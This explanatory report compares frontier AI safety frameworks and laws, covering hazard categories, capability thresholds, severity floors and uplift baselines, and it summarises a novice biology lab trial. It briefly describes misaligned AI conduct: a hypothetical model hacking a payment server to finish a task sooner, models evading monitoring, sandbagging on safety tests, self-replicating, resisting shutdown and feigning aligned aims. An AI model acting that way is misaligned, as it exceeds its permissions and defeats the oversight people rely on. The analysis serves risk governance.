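# Manipulation, misuse and loss of human understanding as hazards from frontier AI models

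## Frontier safety frameworks and the vocabulary of hazards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build these models, and people use the same model to write software, draft letters and look up symptoms. Some of the abilities that make the models useful could also contribute to deaths or very large losses. A model may manipulate people by bypassing or exploiting their judgement to influence what they believe or do. Malicious people may misuse a model to cause harm. There may also be a loss of human understanding, in which people come to know too little about an AI system, or about something it made, to predict, check or correct it.

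Developers address dangers of this sort in frontier safety frameworks, which are their published rules for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

Because "most capable" is too vague for a law, lawmakers have defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at a tenth of that, 10^25. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules doubted that this threshold would remain suitable. In a statement that opens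 the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of those rules, they explained that they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, while estimates put hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years.

### Why the frameworks exist

The first frameworks were voluntary. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic highlighted the original version's promise to pause scaling up models, or delay their release, whenever the company's safety procedures fell behind.

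METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published the same month, made the general case for such policies. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It argued that people who fear a catastrophe and people who think it is too early to worry can both accept a conditional rule, one that halts development only when tests find a dangerous ability and the developer lacks adequate protection against it. The rule depends on reliable tests, and METR admitted that the science of such tests was very new and that they might miss dangers or constantly raise false alarms.

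METR also saw that cautious companies might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. It proposed an exception that would let a developer carry on if the danger from its rivals was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other remedies, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary promises to fall short in any case and did not mean them to replace regulation.

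The European Commission released a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Companies that do not sign the Code must still meet their duties under the Act. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, reports that California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September, with effect from 1 January 2026. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was too uneven to protect the public. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must now write, publish and comply with a framework.

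As a result, some companies keep two documents. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May that its older Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its own practice, while a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, would explain how the company meets the Californian and European rules.

### The basic terms, with one example

A security team can use a model that is good at finding flaws in software to repair its programs before anyone attacks them, but a criminal can use the same model to find a way into a hospital's computers.

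A hazard is a possible source of harm, and here the hazard is the model's skill at finding flaws. The harm is what follows if someone turns that skill on the hospital: cancelled operations, injured patients, lost money. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Lock the model in a sealed computer for two trusted engineers and the hazard is still there, though the risk has shrunk to very little. (In general business standards "risk" can also include uncertainty that turns out well, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out. They adopt the narrower safety sense, and so do the frameworks.)

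The European Code has no entry for "hazard". Its nearest term is "systemic risk source", and the list of sources in the Future of Life Institute's copy distinguishes capabilities from propensities. A capability is something the model can do, while a propensity is how often it does something unprompted or under ordinary instructions. If someone asks the model to find a flaw in a server and it succeeds, that is evidence of capability. If someone asks it only to repair a shop's checkout page and it breaks into the payment company's server to finish sooner, that is evidence of both capability and propensity. A model could be superb at breaking into servers and almost never do so unless asked. The Code also lists affordances, such as access to tools and computing power, because a model that can find flaws poses a greater risk with an internet connection.

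A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework requires extra safeguards. OpenAI has three tiers for cyber offence. In the lowest, the model gives help equivalent to public resources or assists attacks that use known methods. In the middle tier, it removes a bottleneck for small organisations, for instance by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. In the highest, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given a general goal.

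Thresholds specify how capable a model must be, while a severity floor is the minimum harm that a framework or law covers. California's floor is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Using a model to steal $3 million from one firm would do real harm, but it would fall well below this floor and be left to ordinary criminal law.

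A mitigation is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. One example is training the model to refuse an attacker's request. Another is guarding the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, because someone who stole them could remove the refusals.

Older safety fields set limits on risk itself. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, and British nuclear power, where regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. AI developers mostly set limits on capability as a proxy for risk. Capability is easier to test, but it leaves out much of what determines whether harm occurs, such as who wants to attack and how well the targets defend themselves. This makes it hard to show that a safeguard is strong enough,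 or stronger than it needs to be.

### Google's five steps

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, has five steps. Its Critical Capability Levels are thresholds for severe harm. A newer, lower set of thresholds, the Tracked Capability Levels, covers significant but not severe harm.

To identify risks, Google looks for kinds of severe harm that its models might cause and writes scenarios for them. It then traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and bases its thresholds on the "minimal set of capabilities" that a model must have to complete one. In a simplified version of the hospital attack, the attackers must find a flaw, write code that exploits it, get past the defences and spread through the network. If a criminal gang can already do everything except find the flaw, the threshold is the level of flaw-finding skill that a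 model would need to supply that step. If the attackers are novices, the model must supply more of the steps, so the set of capabilities is larger.

The reasoning is that a model without the minimal set of capabilities cannot complete the path, so Google can accept its risk without further safeguards. This holds only for the listed paths, because an unforeseen path might require fewer capabilities. Reaching the threshold also doesn't mean that harm will follow, since that still depends on the attackers, the targets and luck.

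Google's cyber threshold depends on more than capability. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. An assessor therefore has to judge who would attack and with what effect, which is part of the context that a pure capability test leaves out.

Google then assesses the **inherent risk**, which is the risk before any safeguards. It normally does this before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, using tests aimed at the scenarios from the first step. The testers try to give the model the software tools and computing power that a real system built on it would have, because the model may look weaker than it is without them. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, in case a model crosses a critical level between assessments. When it trains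 a new version, it checks whether the gain in ability is large enough to require another full assessment.

These tests can miss abilities, and OpenAI treats a single round of results as a lower bound on what its model can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

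**Mitigate.** When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses it more closely and prepares a response plan. Deployment mitigations apply to the model in use and include training it to refuse requests, monitoring conversations, checking users' identities and closing accounts. Security mitigations protect the model's weights. For the cyber threshold, Google recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. State attackers might also want such a model, but Google argues that automated defence and society's adaptation would reduce the harm from a theft, so the innovation lost to stricter security would probably outweigh the benefits.

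Google assesses the **residual risk**, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Testers would try to trick the flaw-finder into helping with an attack. Google may also consider how widely it plans to release the model and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse. If the model has reached a critical level, staff must add a safety case, which is a checkable argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risk to an acceptable level.

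At Google, an internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company may release a model externally only if it is. Google concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". If a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but it deserves particular suspicion because if every company compares itself with the others, total risk can climb while each step looks small. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect.

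A member of the research organisation GovAI, in the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new lower thresholds but complained that Google does not say who has the power to block a deployment, how it would handle internal disagreement, or where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

The European Code arranges much the same parts in a loop. A company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

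### Where the danger comes from

Frameworks also sort dangers by origin. Misuse occurs when a person or group deliberately uses a model's capabilities to cause harm, like the criminal at the hospital. Misalignment means a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend, like the checkout repairer that broke into a server. In a loss of control, people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, though most misaligned behaviour stops well short of it.

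Structural risk arises from the way many actors and systems interact, not from a single culprit or faulty model. For example, thousands of security teams might use models to find and report flaws in widely used software faster than its volunteer maintainers can fix them. The backlog of known, unfixed flaws would then endanger everyone, even though nobody had misused anything. Google uses the term "structural risk" in its framework without defining it.

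### What the category decides

The category a hazard is placed in affects how developers test for it. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyber offence before it releases a model. It is still developing a way to do this for manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release will often do more good than testing beforehand.

Safeguards also differ, as does the point at which they become compulsory. If Google's engineers used the flaw-finder to build the company's own security systems, Google DeepMind's misuse rules would not require a review of deployment safeguards, because they require one only for releases outside the company. Google DeepMind relies on background checks and access restrictions to deal with insiders. The misalignment rules, which address what a model might do of its own accord, would require a further review because they also cover high-risk internal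 use, and Google lists building internal security infrastructure as an example. These rules also consider evidence about the model's propensities. Other companies set a different point. The technology company G42, for example, requires the safeguards for a threshold to be ready before a model reaches it, according to a rule quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

How a law categorises hazards can determine whether it covers a particular harm. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that evade the control of their developer or user, and cyberattacks or certain serious crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal uses a model to find software flaws but directs the attack himself, even a billion-dollar loss appears to fall outside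 this definition. The European Code covers risks from "enabling" large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, so it could cover the same attack.

Ziosi and colleagues note that badly drawn risk categories can place a dangerous system in the low-risk group, and that developers may exploit definitions to reduce their obligations. Some hazards have no category at all. Google says it keeps looking for new domains of severe risk, but until it adds one for a given hazard, there is no threshold to trigger the later steps.

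## Which hazards the frameworks list

A frontier safety framework applies only to the hazards it lists, and the lists differ, even between two documents from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The governance document the company wrote for regulators covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

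Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers the same four hazards and adds "advanced autonomy", a model's ability to do expert work, including AI research, on its own. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory has a framework that covers seven areas of risk. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied it to recent Chinese and American models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

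In the table, "threshold" means a capability threshold. "Listed" means the document includes the hazard but sets no threshold for it. "No category" means the document does not include the hazard among its risks, though it may mention it elsewhere. "Weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Document | Misuse for weapons | Misuse for cyberattack | Manipulation | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Loss of human understanding |
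|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold (exploratory) | Threshold (lower tier only) | Threshold | No category |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Threshold (biological and chemical); nuclear and radiological listed | Threshold | No category | Listed | Threshold | No category |
| OpenAI, governance framework, May 2026 | Threshold (biological and chemical); nuclear and radiological listed | Threshold | Listed | Threshold (mostly exploratory) | Listed, within loss of control | No category |
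| Microsoft, February 2026 | Threshold | Threshold | Listed | Listed | Threshold, within advanced autonomy | No category |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Threshold (biological and chemical) | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold, split between deception and self-replication | Threshold | No category |
| European Code of Practice, July 2025 | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | No category | No category |
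| California's Senate Bill 53, 2025 | Listed | Listed, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | No category | Listed | No category | No category |

### Why weapons and cyberattacks have thresholds

Every developer's document in the table has thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. The European Code and the California law also list both hazards but leave developers to set the thresholds.

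OpenAI gives the most explicit account of how a hazard earns a threshold. The risk must meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe.
- Nobody could have brought it about in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- People would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

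A biological attack by a novice meets all five criteria. The novice asks a model for instructions, gets help when the laboratory work goes wrong, produces a known pathogen and releases it. Deaths would follow quickly. Testers can check whether a model can give that help. With only the search engines and manuals of 2021, the novice would probably have got stuck.

A campaign that uses a model to mislead voters fits the criteria less well. It could cause harm, but its effect is hard to separate from everything else voters hear. People were also already running misleading campaigns in 2021, and the damage may build up over years. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that decision entirely unconvincing.

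The demand for measurability favours hazards that testers already know how to test, which may not be the worst ones. OpenAI partly makes up for this with "Research Categories", capabilities that it studies without setting thresholds. These leave out manipulation but include a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without direction, to copy itself and resist shutdown, to undermine its safeguards, and to do worse on safety tests than it would in real use.

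Few companies explain their omissions even this far. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers from SaferAI examined 12 companies' documents and gave only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 more than 10% for justifying why they left risks out. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, but neither explains which criterion each excluded risk fails. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, says it excludes nuclear and radiological risks and self-replication because it considers the research on them too immature. That is a fair reason for not setting a precise threshold, but a weaker one for leaving a hazard off the list, since immature research can't show that the hazard is small.

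### Different thresholds under the same heading

Two frameworks can both have a threshold for weapons and still rate the same model differently. Suppose a model gives meaningful help to someone with a basic technical education who wants to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI would rate the model High, the lower of its two levels, and Microsoft would probably do the same. Microsoft would rate the model Critical if it significantly lowered the barriers for someone with almost no relevant skill. OpenAI reserves Critical for a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole engineering process without human help.

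Google sorts attackers by their resources rather than their skill. Its critical level for weapons covers help to "low to medium resourced actors", so a wealthy group of amateurs might fall outside the threshold, even though it was meant to capture people who need a lot of help.

A "Critical" rating also has different consequences at OpenAI and Microsoft. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Microsoft requires further review and mitigation at both High and Critical, with stronger security at Critical. It pauses development if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce.

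Most of the developers' documents set thresholds for automated AI research, though companies measure it differently. Google DeepMind has one level for models that have made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost as the team. Microsoft's highest level, Critical, requires a model to automate the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. A model that could replace Google's researchers at the same cost would therefore reach Google DeepMind's second level but not Microsoft's Critical level.

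One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The model would have to sustain that pace for several months.

Shanghai AI Laboratory uses the heading "uncontrolled AI R&D" for tests of how self-directed development could go wrong, while the American thresholds mostly concern how much of the research a model can do and how quickly. Liu and colleagues test whether a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and whether agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) pick up unsafe shortcuts as they add to their own memory and tools.

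Google recommends its strongest protection for models that automate AI research, because a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build much more powerful ones, including models with the other dangerous capabilities. It rates protection on a scale from the research organisation RAND for how well a developer guards its model weights. Google recommends a little more than level 2 for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, level 3 for models that accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that automate it. It adds that the whole industry must adopt level 4, so the recommendation is a weaker commitment than it first appears.

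### Manipulation, loss of control and the influence of the law

Among the American companies in the table, only Google has a threshold for manipulation, and it calls the threshold exploratory. OpenAI's governance framework has a heading for manipulation in its chapter on risk tiers but lists no tiers under it. Microsoft is researching how to test for manipulation before release and forbids customers from using its AI services to manipulate people.

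If Microsoft found that one model was twice as manipulative as the last, staff could not use the company's capability table to decide whether that was too much. They could still act on their own judgement, but outsiders could not predict what they would do.

Frameworks can also list a harm under an unexpected heading. According to SaferAI's researchers, the catastrophic outcomes that Meta's framework aims to prevent include widespread economic damage from long-form fraud and scams. Scams work by deceiving people, but Meta files this outcome under cyber, so anyone who looked only for the word "manipulation" would miss it.

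Legislation appears to explain much of the recent growth in these lists. Microsoft added manipulation and loss of control in February 2026, and its change log links the update to the European Code, the California act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The European Code lists manipulation alongside weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, while the California act has no category for it. The Code is therefore the more likely reason that Microsoft added manipulation. It is probably also the reason OpenAI covers manipulation, since the hazard appears in the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators but not in its own policy.

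OpenAI's definition of loss of control seems to combine the two legal texts. It covers loss of control in the usual sense, and also a model acting autonomously to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The second part follows the California law, which addresses crimes that a model commits without human oversight. Under this definition, a model that stole money on its own initiative would count as a case of loss of control even if its operators noticed within a minute and switched it off.

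Google has also changed how it treats loss of control. SaferAI's researchers reviewed an earlier version of its framework, which had exploratory critical levels for misalignment but no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. In April 2026 Google merged misalignment with AI research and set a single lower-tier level. It covers models that understand their situation and evade oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Although the level is in a lower tier, Google has taken on more duties. It now commits to reassess such models periodically and to add safeguards if the risk from using them internally is unacceptable.

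The OpenAI list is also due to change. In July 2026 an internal cyber test of OpenAI's models led to a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as of 18 August. The company had also paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

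OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Those changes concern how OpenAI handles a dangerous model and do not add a hazard to its list.

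### Where human understanding comes in

None of the documents in the table has a category for the loss of human understanding. Some touch on it when they discuss the speed of AI research. OpenAI warns that at its Critical level of self-improvement, new capabilities and risks could emerge so quickly that its current oversight practices would fail to identify them. Google DeepMind tracks AI research partly because it could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general.

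Other frameworks address the loss of human understanding by considering whether models can conceal their behavior or abilities. The upper loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's governance framework describe models that can evade monitoring, including monitoring of their written reasoning. Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for deception include checking whether a model deliberately performs badly to hide what it can do.

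People can gradually lose their understanding of a system even when the model that builds it hides nothing and does no AI research. Suppose an electricity company asks a model to rewrite the software that balances supply and demand on its grid. The program works well, so the company lets the model extend it every month. After two years, no engineer can explain the program's decisions or predict how it will respond when a storm takes out three power stations at once.

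Microsoft might well rate that model High for its coding ability. But it would give the same rating if the engineers understood every line, because the threshold measures only what the model can do, not what people can still check.

In its November post, OpenAI wrote that its ability to understand, align and secure its models must stay ahead of their capabilities. It now evaluates how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. But neither of its lists of hazards yet includes a separate threshold at which OpenAI would stop because people understood too little.

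A hazard missing from the lists may stay missing for some time. SaferAI's researchers scored all 12 companies between 0% and 10% on having a process for discovering new kinds of risk. Microsoft's latest document is more encouraging. The company looks for new risks through open-ended testing, discussions with outside experts and reviews of incidents. It adds a risk to the framework only if it judges that the risk threatens national security or public safety on a large scale. The grid example might pass that test after a blackout, but the case would be hard to make beforehand.

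### How large a harm has to be

The lists also use different thresholds for severity. OpenAI's governance framework includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial damage.

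Suppose criminals use a model to break into a hospital group's computers and shut them down for a week. Eighty patients die because treatment is delayed, and the losses come to $3 billion. This harm exceeds both thresholds in the governance framework. It falls far short of the level set in the Preparedness Framework, since it would take 25 such attacks to reach 2,000 deaths.

OpenAI says its other safety work covers harms below the higher threshold, and that it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

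The Preparedness Framework's higher floor could cover some harms that the governance framework's lower floor excludes. The governance framework requires the $1 billion to come from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework's definition does not mention incidents. If a model helped fraudsters steal $300 billion in millions of small thefts, the total would pass the higher floor, but each theft would be far below the lower one.

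California's threshold counts people who are killed or seriously injured. OpenAI's governance framework borrows the number 50 but mentions only deaths, so an attack that killed 10 people and badly injured 100 would exceed California's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's definition of risk includes that figure but isn't limited to it, so other severe harms could also count.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sets its floor at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. The hospital attack would miss its figure for deaths and pass its figure for money, provided xAI accepted that a criminal gang's attack was terrorism. Google and Microsoft give no number.

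OpenAI's two frameworks have different floors but nearly the same thresholds. The top two tiers for biological and chemical weapons in its governance framework match the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, and so does the top tier for cyberattacks.

This is defensible. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon might contribute to 60 deaths or 6,000, depending on the pathogen, the place and the response, so one threshold could serve for both. But in that case the floor has had little influence on where OpenAI put the threshold, and mainly affects which hazards are listed.

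### How few thresholds are numbers

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each company from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, with quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta got 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18% and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

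Quantitative risk thresholds were particularly scarce, and eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for them. Most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", where uplift is how much the model increases a person's chance of success. If a model raised a novice's chance of making a weapon from 2% to 4%, one assessor could call that meaningful because the chance had doubled, while another could dismiss it because the novice would still nearly always fail. OpenAI's threshold of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 is one of the few that two assessors could check against the same figure.

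The frameworks gave even fewer numbers for safeguards. No company scored above 10% for measurable targets, such as a rule that attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help must succeed less than 1% of the time. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity either. OpenAI's figure of thousands of deaths describes how bad an outcome must be to count, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it would accept a one in a million or a one in a hundred chance of that outcome.

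Microsoft defends descriptive thresholds as flexible across different models and contexts while the science of assessing these risks is young. This argument has some force, because nobody has good data on how often an AI-assisted weapons project would succeed, and an invented percentage would look more scientific than it was.

The same flexibility makes a broken promise hard to prove. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but SaferAI's researchers note that it's unclear what would count as a violation. Regulators who want numbers in frameworks would probably have to require them, because under such a law a company that writes "jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time" takes on a legal risk that a company promising "robust safeguards" largely avoids.

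The scores measure what companies wrote rather than how careful they are, so a careless company with a thorough document does well. A company also gets credit for having a threshold, even if it set the threshold far too high. SaferAI's researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Another assessor, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI's researchers put Meta slightly ahead, partly because SaferAI's researchers looked only at the frameworks and penalised phrases such as "may consider".

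Some of the scores are also out of date. The researchers ranked Anthropic first based on version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that December and replaced version 2.2 with version 3 in February 2026.

According to the researchers, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities. xAI published the final framework in August without the specific thresholds.

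## Misuse by malicious actors

An AI model is misused when someone intends to cause harm, the model has a capability that would help, and the help makes a difference to the outcome. A criminal who uses a model to find a way into a hospital's computers meets all three conditions if he would have had more trouble without it. If a hospital technician crashes the same computers by pasting in a model's faulty code, the crash is an accident because nobody intended harm. If the criminal breaks in unaided and uses the model only to fix the spelling in his ransom note, the model makes almost no difference. If an AI agent attacks the hospital when no user wanted it to, that isn't misuse either, because no malicious person is behind the attack.

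Google DeepMind defines misuse risk as the risk that threat actors will cause harm with the critical capabilities of "deployed or exfiltrated models". A deployed model is one that people can use, usually through an app or a paid connection to the company's servers. An exfiltrated model is one whose weights someone has copied without permission. A thief who runs the model on his own computers escapes most of the safeguards. The company can't see what he asks the model or cut off his access.

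Criminals can also steal access to a model without stealing the model itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to leak it. They stole the digital keys that gave one victim access to an AI service, and an attacker used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account was in the victim's name, but the model stayed on its developer's servers, so the developer could still cut the attacker off.

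### Calculating the added harm

A simple formula turns uplift, the rise in a person's chance of success, into an estimate of harm:

added expected harm = number of attempts × rise in the chance of success × harm per success

Suppose that over ten years 100 people try to make and release a dangerous pathogen. A certain model raises each person's chance of success from 1% to 3.5%, and each success kills 500 people. The model then adds 100 × 0.025 × 500 = 1,250 expected deaths. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

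Developers mostly test for the middle term. The other two depend on how many people want to attack and how well society responds, and testing a model cannot measure either.

The formula also assumes that the model leaves the number of attempts unchanged, but a model might encourage people who would otherwise have given up. If 100 people would try without the model and 200 try with it, expected deaths rise from 500 to 3,500. This increase of 3,000 is more than twice the earlier figure, although a test of the model's skill would give the same result in both cases. The formula can also overestimate the increase, because an attacker's chance of success may fall if hospitals use the same model to repair their software.

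### Three baselines

The size of the uplift depends on what evaluators assume the attacker has without the model. Google DeepMind defines all its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Microsoft compares a model with the tools available now, including models that anyone can download.

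The results for the same invented pathogen example differ greatly between these baselines. In the table, an attacker with the new model always has a 3.5% chance. The chance with 2021 tools is slightly lower than in a present-day world without generative AI, on the assumption that other tools, such as commercial laboratory services, have improved since then.

| Baseline | Chance of success without the new model | Rise with the new model | Added expected deaths |
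|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 2.7 percentage points | 1,350 |
| Today without generative AI (Google DeepMind) | 1.0% | 2.5 percentage points | 1,250 |
| Tools available today, including open models (Microsoft) | 3.0% | 0.5 percentage points | 250 |

Microsoft's baseline moves because each new model becomes one of the available tools once it is on the market. Suppose five models are released one after another, and each raises an attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point, adding 250 expected deaths. If every developer accepts any increase below 300 expected deaths, all five models pass, even though together they raise the chance from 1% to 3.5% and add 1,250 expected deaths. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect, in which no single assessment shows a large increase.

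There is still a good case for a moving baseline, because a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what its own decision will change. If attackers can already download a model that is almost as capable, withholding the new one saves few lives. A fixed baseline can also lead to counting the same harm several times. Suppose five companies release equally capable models in the same month. Measured against a world without generative AI, each is responsible for 1,250 deaths, which makes 6,250 in total. But the same 100 attackers are choosing among the five models, so the real increase is still about 1,250.

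A moving baseline helps a developer decide whether to release a particular model, while a fixed one shows how far the danger has grown and whether society needs better defences. Google sets its thresholds against a fixed baseline but can take rival models into account when making release decisions. Developers could publish the risk measured against both baselines, which would make a gradual increase easier to see.

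Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the biological risk from Beam, an open model whose weights anyone can download, as "Limited". This rating means that Beam does not materially worsen the risk relative to comparable open models, so the baseline shifts as those models change.

One of the tests covered laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. Beam answered 61% of the questions correctly and came first among 13 open models, but the top five were within one percentage point of one another. By that comparison Beam adds very little. However, the test's developer, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that a score of 31% is already better than the median expert's, and all 13 models beat it. An assessor who used the tools of 2021 as the baseline would have had much more to explain. (Answering questions about laboratory work is far from doing it, so high scores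 alone don't prove uplift under any baseline.)

Reflection AI also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used an existing open model, Kimi K3. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, and an expert scored the plans. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

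Reflection AI acknowledged that the result wasn't statistically significant, yet concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The scores of zero partly support this conclusion. But every group had a model, so the trial couldn't measure uplift over having no AI. The person who scored 56 also deserves more attention than an outlier usually gets, because a biological attack needs only one person to succeed.

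### Novices in the laboratory

The best public evidence on whether models help beginners with physical work comes from a larger trial that included people without a model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked, so the comparison resembles Google's baseline.

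Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory over eight weeks to complete tasks that together modelled the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

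Only nine people completed the three core tasks. Four had used the models (5.2% of that group) and five had not (6.6% of that group). Chance could easily explain the difference.

With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Under the 95% confidence interval, a model could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. At the success rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

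Other measures were more favourable to the models. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them the model group had a higher completion rate than the internet group.

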